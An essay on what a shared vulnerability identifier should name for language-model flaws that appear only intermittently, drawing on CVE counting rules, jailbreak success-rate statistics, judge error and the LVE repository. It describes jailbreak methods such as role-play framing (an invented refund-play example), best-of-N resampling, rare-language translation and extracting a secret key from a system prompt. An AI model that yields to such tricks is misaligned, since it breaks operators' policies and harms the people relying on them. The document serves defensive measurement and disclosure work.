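# What a shared identifier should name when a language model's flaw appears only some of the time

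## Identifiers for software flaws and the rule for counting them

A vulnerability identifier is a public label for one flaw in software. The best known are CVE numbers, such as CVE-2023-44487, which come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program. When a security scanner, a vendor's bulletin and a news story all use the same number, a reader can be confident that they concern the same flaw, and can look up which products have it and which update removes it. The program began in 1999. Before then, according to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it was hard to combine information from separate databases and tools.

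A flaw in a language model is usually a tendency to do the wrong thing on some attempts and not on others, across many different wordings of a request, rather than an error at a particular line of code. Other companies' models often do the same wrong thing, and the problem may vanish or come back when a company replaces one model with another. So it isn't obvious what a shared identifier for such a flaw should name. It could name the exact text that triggered the flaw, the general trick behind that text, the model, or the wrong thing the model did. Ordinary software is a useful comparison because the people who run the CVE program have had to decide many thousands of times what counts as one flaw.

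### What a CVE number is, and what it isn't

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, 2026, many organizations serve as authorities that assign CVE numbers, including software and hardware makers, open-source projects, national computer security teams, and companies that run bug bounties. Each has a declared scope, often its own products, and the first right to number flaws within it. If a flaw is already public and the authority with the best claim declines to number it or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising organization decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, directs someone else to assign the number.

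Each number comes with a record, which must give at least one product that has or may have the flaw, the flaw's type or cause, a prose description and a public reference. It should also list the versions that no longer have the flaw. An authority may later merge two records, split one into several, or reject a duplicate.

The CVE program's definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first is "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is broader and covers conditions or behaviors that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "instance" distinguishes a CVE number from several other labels that appear alongside it.

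The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of mistakes. CWE-400, "Uncontrolled Resource Consumption", covers any program that lets an outsider use up its memory or processor time. Any number of CVE records can point to that entry.

MITRE, the American non-profit that serves as the CVE program's secretariat, maintains ATT&CK, a catalog of techniques attackers use, such as phishing or flooding a server with traffic. An attacker can use the same technique against products that have no flaw in common, and phishing can succeed without any software flaw because it relies on deceiving a person. MITRE's companion catalog for attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, has an entry for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

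The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades severity from 0 to 10. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attacker can work over a network, whether the attack needs a password, and whether it exposes data, alters it, or takes the service down. A formula then turns the answers into a number. Many unrelated flaws score 7.5, so a score can't identify a flaw, and a CVE number doesn't show how severe a flaw is. At a forum whose notes the CVE Program (2026) published, Ray Carney of the security firm Tenable said that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but an organization deciding what to fix first needs other information, such as whether attackers are exploiting the vulnerability and whether they can reach the organization's own systems.

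### Five jobs

People use a CVE number for at least five different things. With ordinary software the five mostly coincide, so it is easy to forget that they are different.

1. Recognizing duplicates. A maintainer with ten new reports needs to know whether there are ten problems or one. Deciding that two reports describe the same flaw is deduplication. It takes real labor: Ken Williams of Broadcom told the same forum that companies find a flaw themselves, then receive the identical finding from outside months later and have to sort it out again.

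2. Notifying those affected. If a flaw sits in a library that forty products include, forty makers need to hear about it. An authority that numbers a flaw in somebody else's product should, under the rules, make a good-faith effort to tell the supplier.

3. Telling users whether they are exposed. Someone running a particular version of a particular server wants a yes or a no. Even for ordinary software the answer can be hard to get, and Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat blamed inconsistent product names and incomplete identifiers.

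4. Verifying a fix. The vendor declares the flaw fixed (closure), and somebody other than the vendor should be able to check.

5. Counting. Did this vendor have more flaws this year than last? Any answer depends on how much one number covers.

The second job is already going badly for AI. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Companies and databases that receive a report do not pass it on to others by default. A researcher who finds a flaw in several developers' models therefore has to report it to each of them, on forms that require different information and range from 7 to 53 fields. A shared identifier wouldn't forward the report, but it could let the recipients discover that they all had the same one, depending on what the identifier named.

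### The counting rule

The number of CVE identifiers assigned to a group of flaws once depended on the type of vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, proposed basing the number on whether the flaws were "independently fixable" instead, and that idea is now central to the counting rule.

The glossary that accompanies the previous edition of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025) defines a flaw as independently fixable if somebody can repair it without having to repair another flaw. A fix is any change to software that remedies or mitigates the problem, whether people call it a patch, an update or an upgrade.

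The current edition builds on this in a handful of clauses. (Capitals mark how binding a clause is: MUST is mandatory, SHOULD is a recommendation.) Clause 4.2.11 is the basic one:

> CNAs SHOULD assign different CVE IDs to different, Independently Fixable Vulnerabilities.

Under clause 4.2.12, an authority that can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable "SHOULD assign a single CVE ID". Flaws that depend on each other count as one vulnerability, even if a programmer might describe them as separate mistakes. The CVE Program gives the example of a buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of the memory set aside for it) that happens only when a number has first grown too large for its own storage.

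Clause 4.2.13 covers a flaw that turns up in several products. If the products are vulnerable "because they share the vulnerable code", the authority "MUST NOT assign more than one CVE ID". If they don't share the code, or the authority is uncertain whether they do, it "SHOULD assign different CVE IDs". Doubt about fixes, by contrast, leads to a single ID.

Clause 4.2.14 covers products that become vulnerable by using another product's functionality or by following a specification, such as the published standard for a network protocol. If there is a secure way to use the specification, the authority "MUST assign a CVE ID to each known vulnerable implementation", presumably because each implementer could have avoided the flaw. If there is no secure way, it "MUST assign a single CVE ID", since the fault lies in the specification. When the authority is unsure, it should assign a separate ID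 to each implementation.

The CVE Program says authorities have to use their judgment in interpreting "independently fixable". It tells them to lean toward assigning a number when they can't reach a clear decision, so that people have something to call the problem. Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, writes in its commentary *The CVE program's new rules* that "much ambiguity" remains about flaws in dependencies, protocols and frameworks.

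### One number for many vendors

The best-known hard case is HTTP/2 Rapid Reset. HTTP/2 is a version of the protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate, and it lets a browser send many requests over one connection, each in its own "stream". Servers limit how many streams a connection may have open at once. *CVE-2023-44487* (Coopersmith, 2023), a message to an open-source security mailing list, explains that an attacker repeatedly opens a stream and immediately cancels it. The server has to set up and tear down each stream, but the connection never reaches the limit because the canceled streams don't stay open. If the attacker does this enough, the server can no longer serve anyone else.

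Google, Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud division and others disclosed the problem on October 10, 2023, after attackers had been exploiting it for some months. The whole problem received one identifier, CVE-2023-44487. Coopersmith's message that day listed 15 open-source projects with something to report about it, including nginx, Node.js, Tomcat and the Go language, all under that identifier.

The identifier worked very well as a name. MITRE's *CVE-2023-44487* (2023), the official record, has more than a hundred links to advisories, patches and news stories from companies and projects that otherwise had no reason to agree on a name. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a weakness type, CWE-400, and a CVSS score of 7.5 to the record. The score reflects an attack over the network that takes little skill and no password, and that severely affects availability but not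 the secrecy or integrity of data.

The record is a poor guide to whether a user is exposed. MITRE entered "n/a" in the fields for the affected vendor, product and version. CISA's supplement lists one product, HTTP version 2.0, which is the protocol itself. Administrators had to follow the record's links to find out whether a given server was affected, and the answers differed. Two of the links lead to notices that HAProxy and hyper, which both handle HTTP/2 traffic, were unaffected. There was also no single fix to verify, because each project wrote its own.

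Those unaffected programs also make the single number hard to reconcile with the current counting rule. If some software handled HTTP/2 without failing, there was a secure way to use the specification, and clause 4.2.14 would require a number for each vulnerable implementation. One could reply that the protocol itself allows the abuse and that the unaffected programs had added protections. MITRE's description, which begins "The HTTP/2 protocol allows a denial of service", fits that view. But MITRE gave no reason in the record for using one number, and other authorities didn't treat the question as settled. The database GCVE has a separate record, CVE-2023-39325, for Rapid Reset in Go's own web library. It describes a particular limit that the library failed to enforce and the change that now enforces it.

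In 2024, a broadly similar attack received several CVE numbers instead of a single umbrella number. Researchers had found another way to exhaust HTTP/2 servers, by sending an endless run of "continuation" frames, which are pieces of a request header that never ends. CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, listed one CVE number for Node.js and others for other implementations. Like the earlier attack, this one used HTTP/2, caused the same sort of damage, and affected many vendors.

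### Two numbers for one product

In the opposite case, in January 2026, somebody asked GitHub, which acts as a numbering authority for open-source projects, for one number to cover one security advisory. GitHub reserved the number on January 22 but rejected it two days later because the advisory described more than one vulnerability. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24402 REJECTED* (2026) shows that GitHub quoted clause 4.2.11 and said the requester could either split the advisory and request a number for each flaw, or dispute that the flaws were independently fixable.

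The rule is strict because a vendor may fix one bug in a product and not another. Suppose a photo program crashes on a malformed image and also stores passwords unencrypted. If both bugs have the same number and the vendor repairs only the crash, the number can't be correctly marked open or closed. Users can't tell what "fixed" means, and a scanner that checks for the number will be wrong about one of the bugs.

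Rapid Reset led to the discovery of another flaw that was easy to confuse with it. A researcher testing Apache's web server with a homemade Rapid Reset client noticed that the server kept memory from canceled requests until the connection closed, so a busy enough connection might use up the server's memory. The symptom was similar and the test traffic was the same, but this was a different mistake with its own fix, and it got its own number, CVE-2023-45802. GCVE lists Apache server versions 2.4.17 through 2.4.57 as affected and 2.4.58 as fixed.

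### What the rule takes for granted

That Apache bug fits the counting rule about as well as any flaw can, and it has four properties that the rule implicitly relies on.

a) A located cause. A programmer can point to the code that fails to release the memory. Without a location it is hard to say what "share the vulnerable code" would mean, and whether two flaws are independently fixable becomes a guess.

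b) A repeatable trigger. In normal use the chance of hitting the bug is very low, yet the test client brings it on at will. Anyone who doubts the report can run the client and see.

c) Numbered versions. The rules do allow dates in place of version numbers, and there is a tag for products that exist only as hosted services, so an online product isn't shut out. But somebody then has to know on which date the product changed.

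d) A discrete fix. Version 2.4.57 has the flaw and version 2.4.58 doesn't.

Software flaws sometimes don't fit these conditions. Some bugs appear only when two operations collide in time, and some patches fix only part of a problem (clause 4.2.8 lets the authority give the remaining part a new number or keep the old one). Language model flaws normally fit none of the four conditions well. The behavior comes from billions of weights, the numbers set during training, and usually nobody can identify the ones at fault. Vendors often respond with more training or an added filter, which tends to make the bad behavior rarer without ruling it out.

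The same trigger may produce a flaw only some of the time because of how language models generate text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes new probabilities from the text with that token added. An early draw can therefore determine the rest of the reply. For example, a reply that happens to start with "Of course" may end in a promise, but one that starts with "I'm sorry" probably won't. An operator can turn off the random draw by always taking the most likely token, but most users of a public chatbot can't. Even without the random draw, tiny differences in the arithmetic can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

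### Flaws in AI and flaws found by AI

Much of the current discussion of AI and vulnerabilities is about AI tools that find bugs in ordinary software, not about flaws in language models. These tools were the subject of the CVE program's forum in July 2026, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. The complaints there were about volume, false alarms and duplicate reports. A memory bug that an AI tool finds in a web server is an ordinary software flaw. It has a location, the server has version numbers, and the counting rule applies easily. The same is true of a bug in the code that runs a language model.

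The flaws at issue here are behavioral flaws, meaning model behavior that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or proper use, with or without an attacker. This follows Longpre and colleagues' definition of "flaw" and is broader than the CVE program's definition of a vulnerability, which requires an effect on security. The CVE rules forbid authorities from basing a decision solely on the fact that the technology is AI, but that alone doesn't settle whether flaws in models get CVE numbers in practice.

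### A running example: the refund play

An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A shop that gives no refunds on sale items puts an assistant on its website and instructs it not to promise them. When a customer asks for a refund on a sale coat, the assistant politely refuses. The customer then asks it to act out a scene from a play in which a clerk handles the same request, and the assistant promises the refund while playing the clerk.

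Three people report this. The first wrote about a stage play, the second about a rehearsal and the third about a radio drama. The first two used the shop's assistant, which runs on a model from vendor A. The third used another shop's assistant, which has the same refund policy but runs on a model from vendor B. A week later vendor A replaces its model with a newer one under the same product name and tells nobody. The first reporter tries the same wording again, and this time the assistant refuses.

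Each report contains a prompt, meaning one exact input, including any system message (the operator's standing instructions) and the earlier turns of the conversation. The three prompts all use one technique, a general method of attack that many different prompts can carry out. Here, the technique is to frame a request as theater. It also shows transfer, meaning that it works on a model other than the one on which someone first found it. A model version is one fixed set of weights, not the product name, and vendor A has now served two versions under the same name. The customers used a deployed system, which is a model version together with its system prompt, filters, tools and settings. The failure behavior is what the model wrongly does, whatever input caused it. In this case, the model promises a refund that the shop forbids.

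The counting rule gives two flaws here, one for each vendor. Vendor A could quite possibly fix the stage-play wording and leave the rehearsal wording working, but no one knows in advance, and under clause 4.2.12 that doubt means the two reports on its model share a single number. Clause 4.2.13 requires separate numbers for the two vendors unless their products are known to share vulnerable code, and the models have different weights, though perhaps similar training. The result is usable, but at least half of it comes from a clause meant for cases in which the authority can't tell, and the same doubt would decide the count if another hundred wordings arrived.

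The number of flaws depends on the unit, the kind of thing that one identifier stands for. If the unit is the prompt, the three reports describe three flaws. If it is the technique, they describe one, which also covers every other shop whose assistant fails when a request is presented as part of a play. If it is the model version, they describe two, or three if vendor A's new model still fails sometimes, which one refusal can't rule out. If it is the failure behavior, they describe one flaw, but it differs from the technique flaw because it would also cover a customer who got the same forbidden promise without mentioning the theater.

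## Flaws that appear only some of the time

The first person to report the refund flaw later got a refusal from vendor A's new model, but one refusal is weak evidence that the flaw is gone. An assistant that promises the refund on six attempts out of a hundred still refuses on the other 94. A useful report therefore has to include the success rate, the share of attempts under a stated test procedure in which the failure occurs.

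Suppose that, before vendor A replaces its model, a tester writes ten versions of the theatrical request, sends each one 20 times to each shop's assistant, and reads all the replies. The assistant that uses vendor A's model (model A) promises the refund in 12 of 200 replies (6%), while the one that uses vendor B's model (model B) does so in 3 of 200 (1.5%).

Another 200 tries would give somewhat different counts. A 95% confidence interval allows for this by using a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such tests. The Wilson method, a standard choice for small counts, gives an interval of about 3.5 to 10.2% for model A and about 0.5 to 4.3% for model B. The intervals overlap a little, but model A probably does fail more often. If the two rates were equal, 15 failures would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 3 only about 3% of the time. The size of the difference is less certain,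 since the counts are consistent with model A failing anywhere from slightly more often to over ten times as often.

### What the rate depends on

A second tester could easily get a different rate from the same model by choosing other wordings, changing the temperature (how randomly the model picks each token), allowing more tries per request, or judging the replies more strictly. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how large some of these effects can get. They ran eight jailbreak methods against three small open-weight models with the same 50 harmful requests and judged the replies in three ways.

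One method translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. It had the highest success rate of the eight methods, 96.0%, when keyword matching counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It had the lowest, 2.7%, when a larger language model graded how specific and convincing each answer was. Many replies neither refused nor answered the request. On Vicuna, one of the models tested, 31 of 50 replies just translated the request back into English.

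The number of tries also affected the results. On Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewords the request beat one that uses a fictional scenario by 32 percentage points when rewording was allowed up to 25 replies per request and the fictional scenario was allowed one. When each was allowed at most five, rewording lost by 50 points, although the researchers had also reduced the number of separate searches it ran. Such results are hard to compare partly because researchers use "attack success rate" for two quantities. It can mean the share of replies that fail, as in the refund test, or the share of requests for which at least one of the permitted replies fails, which rises as the tester permits more replies.

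Testers also have to decide whether to attack a model alone or together with its safeguards. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) includes how often models refuse harmful requests. For this index, the firm tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers. A low refusal rate for an open-weight model is therefore weak evidence about a product that puts a filter in front of that model.

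Measuring how often a flaw appears requires a rule for counting empty replies. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models. An attack that searches through many rewordings succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. But Fable 5 returned nothing far more often, and among attempts that got a reply, the rates were 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5.

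### "Cannot reproduce"

Vendor B now receives the report, tries the request 20 times, gets 20 refusals and writes back that it cannot reproduce the problem. If the true rate is 1.5%, this happens about 74% of the time, so it proves very little. If every try has the same probability p of failure, and no try affects another, the chance of at least one failure in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

because (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all k tries go well.

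| True rate | Chance that 20 tries show no failure | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 29% | 49 |
| 1.5% | 74% | 199 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

A report of "3 failures in 200 tries", with the prompts and settings, is therefore much more useful to vendor B than a screenshot of one bad reply. With it, the vendor knows to plan for a few hundred tries. Even 200 might not reproduce the flaw, because the interval for model B's failure rate goes down to 0.5%.

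The same arithmetic helps an attacker who keeps trying. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) found that automatically trying many small variations of a request gets past safeguards far more often than trying once. On an older model, even the variations may be unnecessary. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 their 50 harmful requests unaltered, 100 times each, at an ordinary temperature. With one reply per request, none of the three judges had found any successes. With 100, the model that graded answers found at least one success for half of the requests. Keyword matching found at least one for every request, but some of the replies were incoherent or off topic.

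An attacker usually needs only one success, but *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as successful only if all k tries succeed. A prompt that works 60% of the time has a 99% chance of working at least once in five tries, which is the relevant figure for a vendor worried about attackers. Its chance of working on all five is only 8%, which matters more to a researcher who wants to demonstrate the flaw on stage.

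### When tries aren't independent

The formula is inaccurate if some wordings cause failures much more often than others. Suppose one wording caused all 12 of model A's failures in its 20 tries, and the other nine wordings caused none. The overall rate is still 6%, so the formula predicts that 20 tries of a wording picked at random will produce a failure 71% of the time, but only one wording in ten produces any. The confidence interval is also too narrow, because the 200 tries used only ten wordings and so are not independent examples of the technique.

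In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each request its own success probability and estimate how those probabilities are distributed. They assume a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the share of requests for which all N tries fail shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small if many requests have a success probability near zero.

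For example, suppose 40% of requests have failed on all of their first 100 tries and α is 0.4. After 1,000 tries, about 16% will still not have succeeded. If every request had the same success probability, only about one in ten thousand would remain. Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, simple variations of the text had a lower success rate than a rival method at first, but a higher one by 15 tries.

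Researchers disagree about how far such curves can be trusted. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that success under repeated sampling does not follow a clean power law (a curve of the form N^(−α)). Predicting the rate for a million tries from a few hundred is therefore guesswork, even with a formula.

Success at triggering a flaw varies as much between people as between prompts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that also runs attack contests. In a contest held in November 2026, 4,508 entrants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. If every message had had that chance, anyone who sent 200 would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, yet only 1,179 entrants succeeded at all. Some no doubt sent just a few messages, but skill and the choice of target presumably mattered a lot, since the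 success rate per message ranged from 0.3% on the hardest model to 11.4% on the easiest.

Tries also aren't independent if an operator has turned off the random draw, because 20 copies of a prompt then produce nearly the same reply and amount to about one try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of tries. A result near 1 means that the replies varied. The formula for independent tries also doesn't describe an attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next prompt, because the chance of success then changes from one try to the next.

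### How many clean tries show a fix

If n tries produce no failure, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This "rule of three" follows from the formula for repeated tries: at a rate of 3/n, n clean tries in a row happen only about 5% of the time. (The approximation is poor when n is tiny. The first reporter's single refusal rules out only rates above 95%.)

Two hundred tries without a forbidden promise would put the rate for vendor A's new model below 1.5%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such tries. Even at a rate of 0.1%, 100,000 customers trying the request would get about 100 forbidden promises.

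Showing that a fix helped at all can take nearly as much testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the flaw's rate from 6% to 3%, a tester needs about 750 tries on each of the old and new models, but Vendor A has already withdrawn the old one.

All of these bounds apply only to the inputs tested. Three thousand clean tries of the stage-play wording put no limit on the rate for the radio-drama wording, and a vendor that had trained its model to refuse the reported wording would pass even if it had fixed little else. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, rewrote most of the public jailbreaks they collected because they assumed that vendors patch widely circulated texts.

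A vendor could also pass a closure test for the refund flaw by making the assistant refuse to discuss refunds at all. Artificial Analysis guards against this sort of fix by scoring models on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The closure test would likewise need cases in which the customer is entitled to a refund.

### When the judge is wrong

Testers usually have language models judge the replies, because few people want to read 3,000 of them. Timm and colleagues used three automated graders and counted a success only if all three agreed. They checked the graders' combined judgments against human labels for 600 replies. The graders matched the human labels 89.0% of the time, wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies and missed 23.6% of the real successes. These figures were calculated after reviewers rechecked the 84 disagreements, without knowing which labels came from people,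 and changed the human label in 18.

Errors of that size matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a judge with the same error rates graded the refund test. Model B really makes a promise in 1.5% of its replies. The judge would correctly flag about 1.1% of replies and mistakenly flag about another 2.3%, so the measured rate would be 3.4%, two-thirds of it false alarms. Model A's measured rate would be 6.7%, so a fourfold difference between the models would look like a twofold one.

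Repeated tries make a false alarm more likely. If the judge's mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless replies to a request about 90% of the time. A tester who counts a request as broken whenever any reply is flagged could therefore count nearly every request as broken on a model that never fails. Missed failures also weaken a closure test. If the judge misses 23.6% of failures, bounding the failure rate at 0.1% takes about 3,900 tries with no flagged reply, rather than the 3,000 needed with a judge that misses none.

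One remedy is to check the flagged replies again. Franco had a panel of five language models from different vendors review every reply that a quicker automated scorer had marked as a success, and at least four of the five had to agree. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the apparent successes, depending on the target and the attack. Of the 6,840 replies reviewed, the most lenient judge labeled 66.5% harmful and the strictest 20.0%.

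The number of votes required changes the results a good deal. On the two attacks that all three models faced, Opus 4.8's rate was 10.39% when one vote was enough, 5.76% when four were required and 1.37% when the panel had to be unanimous. Fable 5 did best under every rule. Opus 4.8 did worst when one or two votes were enough, and Fable 5.1 did worst when more were required.

The panel doesn't receive the failures that the quick scorer missed, so it can't recover them. No one has audited its verdicts by hand on a large scale. Franco reports from small manual samples that about a fifth of the confirmed replies opened with a refusal or a disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content anyway, so a person checking them has to read to the end. This is feasible when the failure is rare. If a judge flags 2.3% of 3,000 harmless replies, a person has about 70 to read.

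### Two public measures

Gray Swan and FAR.AI both publish rankings of how well models resist jailbreaks, but they report very different quantities. For its chemical and biological tests, Gray Swan reports the "chance of a break within one attempt". In November 2026, this was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The measure is easy to understand, but converting it to a chance over 50 attempts raises the problem of whether attempts are independent. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so vendors and other testers can't rerun them.

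FAR.AI estimates the dollar cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a subject area such as chemistry or hacking. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), contrasts a universal jailbreak with a "lucky one-off". Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 random combinations of known tricks and another 500 chosen by an expert. They tried each combination on eight requests per subject and dropped those that worked on fewer than half. They tested the rest on 24 new requests and then on the full set of 72.

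In July 2026, the random search cost about $58 per universal jailbreak found for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two, Timm and colleagues applied the rule of three, this time to jailbreaks rather than replies, and estimated that finding a universal jailbreak this way, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed attacker. For hacking requests on Grok 4.5, the announcement gives $24. A fuller calculation in the study gives $206 for an attacker who screens each candidate cheaply before testing it properly, and $954 for one who doesn't screen. The fuller calculation also discounts near-copies, so ten variations on one trick don't count as ten separate weaknesses. The models ranked in the same order under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

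Judge error probably makes the study undercount universal jailbreaks. If a jailbreak works on 90% of requests and the graders miss 23.6% of successes evenly, it scores about 69% and falls below the bar.

The 75% bar also excludes weaknesses that show up in other tests. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Franco's panel confirmed 393 successes in 7,826 attempts on the same model. These results are compatible because Franco's attacker adapted its prompts to the model's replies, while FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of this edition, and because Franco counted single successes across a much wider range of harmful requests. The refund flaw would not register on FAR.AI's measure even if one wording triggered it 60% of the time.

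### Does a flaw need a minimum rate?

A language model gives a nonzero probability to almost any sequence of tokens. If every rate above zero counts as a flaw, then nearly every model has nearly every flaw, and an identifier can't distinguish affected models from the others. Vendors could also never close a record, because no number of tries without the flaw can prove that its rate is zero. If the record instead set a threshold, such as 0.1% under a stated procedure, a vendor could meet it and an outsider could check the result.

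The harm from a given failure rate depends on how many people try and on what happens when the model fails. At 0.1%, an attacker who can make 1,000 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A shop might accept that rate for coat refunds, but it shouldn't accept it from an agent that can delete its customer records. Ordinary software doesn't offer a precedent for a minimum failure rate either. The CVE program's definition of a vulnerability doesn't mention frequency, and a bug that appears only when two operations overlap can still get a CVE number.

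A threshold also gives people more reason to argue about measurement. If it were 1%, the 200 tries on model B would not be enough to tell whether that model has the flaw, because the confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 0.5% to 4.3%. Testers can also change the rate through their choice of prompts. If one wording triggers the flaw 60% of the time, adding nine wordings that never trigger it lowers the average to 6%, and adding 99 lowers it to 0.6%.

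It seems sensible to treat opening and closing a record separately, because most arguments for a threshold concern closing and most arguments against it concern opening. Nguyen and colleagues point out that one successful jailbreak demonstrates a vulnerability but doesn't show how consistently the attack works. One success is enough reason to name the problem, with the measured rate and the procedure recorded next to the name. A threshold could still determine when the vendor may call the flaw fixed.

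The main risk of opening records so easily is assigning many identifiers to replies that never recur. Requiring a second failure within a stated number of fresh tries would remove most of them. It would also help to send the plain request, without the trick, the same number of times. If the shop's assistant promises the refund just as often when nobody mentions a play, then mentioning one isn't causing the failure.

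## The specific prompt as the unit

If one failure is enough to open a record, the simplest thing to identify is the input that caused it. In the strict version, every prompt gets its own identifier, and two reports share one only if their prompts match character for character, including the system message and any earlier turns. In a looser version, each template gets an identifier. A template is a fixed text with slots for the parts that vary. One for the refund flaw might have a slot for the item of clothing and another for the kind of performance.

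The strict version needs no judgment, since a computer can check whether two texts are identical. Anyone who has the prompt can replay it on any model, as many times as its success rate requires. The prompt therefore makes a good regression test, a test that programmers rerun after each change to check that an old bug hasn't come back. The first person to report the refund flaw ran a crude one by trying the same wording on vendor A's new model.

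Old prompts sometimes keep working on new models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that a public prompt for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, worked unchanged on the new model. The best argument for giving a specific prompt its own identifier comes from FAR.AI's tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, also an open-weight model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that one fixed short text raised the share of harmful requests the model helped with from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%. Vendors and testers would have good reason to want a common name for that text.

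### The LVE project

The Language Model Vulnerabilities and Exposures (LVE) project built a public repository of language model failures. According to its documentation, the project aimed to go beyond anecdotes by recording the exact prompts, settings and model versions behind each failure. The repository sorts entries into five categories (privacy, reliability, responsibility, security and trust), and each entry has a separate folder for every affected model.

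The folder holds a configuration file and "instances", which are logs of actual runs. The configuration file contains a short description, the model's name, a prompt template, a list of the template's slots, and the settings for a checker, a small program that marks each reply safe or unsafe. To add an instance, a contributor fills in the slots, and the LVE software sends the prompt, applies the checker and saves the result.

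In the documentation's main example, the system message contains a secret key that the model must not reveal, and the user asks for the key in encoded form. The checker searches the reply for the unencoded key. One instance, from October 9, 2023, records the slot values, a temperature of zero, the full reply and a failed check. The check failed because the model had written the key in plain text. A reply with only the encoded key would have passed, although anyone who knew the encoding could have decoded it.

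An instance normally covers one run. The LVE Project's *Prompt* page explains that a contributor can also have the software repeat a prompt a set number of times and give all the replies to the checker together, which would let an entry test how often a failure occurs. Checkers can edit a reply before the software saves it, and the project's *Checker* page recommends this for toxic or private text.

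An LVE entry therefore names a template, a model and a test for failure. In the example, the model is the least exact of the three. It is given as "gpt-3.5-turbo", a name OpenAI used for several versions, so a reader has to guess from the date of the run which version replied. The template is also loose, because one of its two slots accepts any request. A contributor could enter an entirely different attack there, and the software would log the result under the same entry. The documentation tells people to create a new entry for a failure that no existing entry covers, which leaves them to decide what counts as covered.

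The project appears to be dormant. Its repository was last changed on March 12, 2024 and has 19 open issues, according to the listing *lve-org/lve* on Good First Issue, a site that helps programmers find open-source projects. This is weak evidence against using the specific prompt as the unit, since volunteer projects often stop for lack of time or money.

JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, was a less formal collection of templates. Users uploaded texts meant to get past a model's safeguards when combined with any harmful request, and other users voted on whether they worked. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes the voting as a running signal of success, because users could change their votes when a prompt stopped working. It reports that the most popular entry on June 9, 2023, was "Dev Mode v2". So users already had names for particular prompts, and the "v2" suggests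 that they also had to deal with prompts that changed.

### Rewordings, translations and conversations

Under the strict rule, a German translation of the stage-play request would count as a fourth flaw, after the three reported wordings, and correcting a typo in that translation would create a fifth. A template with a slot for the kind of performance could cover the three original wordings, but only if its author thought to add that slot. It would still miss a customer's request that described the same scene in a different order.

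Customers also can't report the whole prompt, because they don't see the system message. Two customers who type identical words into two shops' assistants have sent different prompts, and neither can tell. The shop could supply the system message, but it might prefer not to publish it.

Conversations cause a further difficulty because a prompt includes the model's earlier replies, which vary from one try to the next. LVE leaves those replies blank in the template. The software sends the first message, inserts the model's answer, and then sends the second. This works when the user's messages are written in advance, but it can fail when they respond to what the model said. For example, a customer might dispute the reason an assistant gave for a refusal. On the next try the assistant may give another reason, and the customer's second message would no longer make sense.

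A registry that numbered each successful prompt could also fill up with entries from a single study. FAR.AI's automated tests for its jailbreak rankings ran several hundred thousand prompts, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

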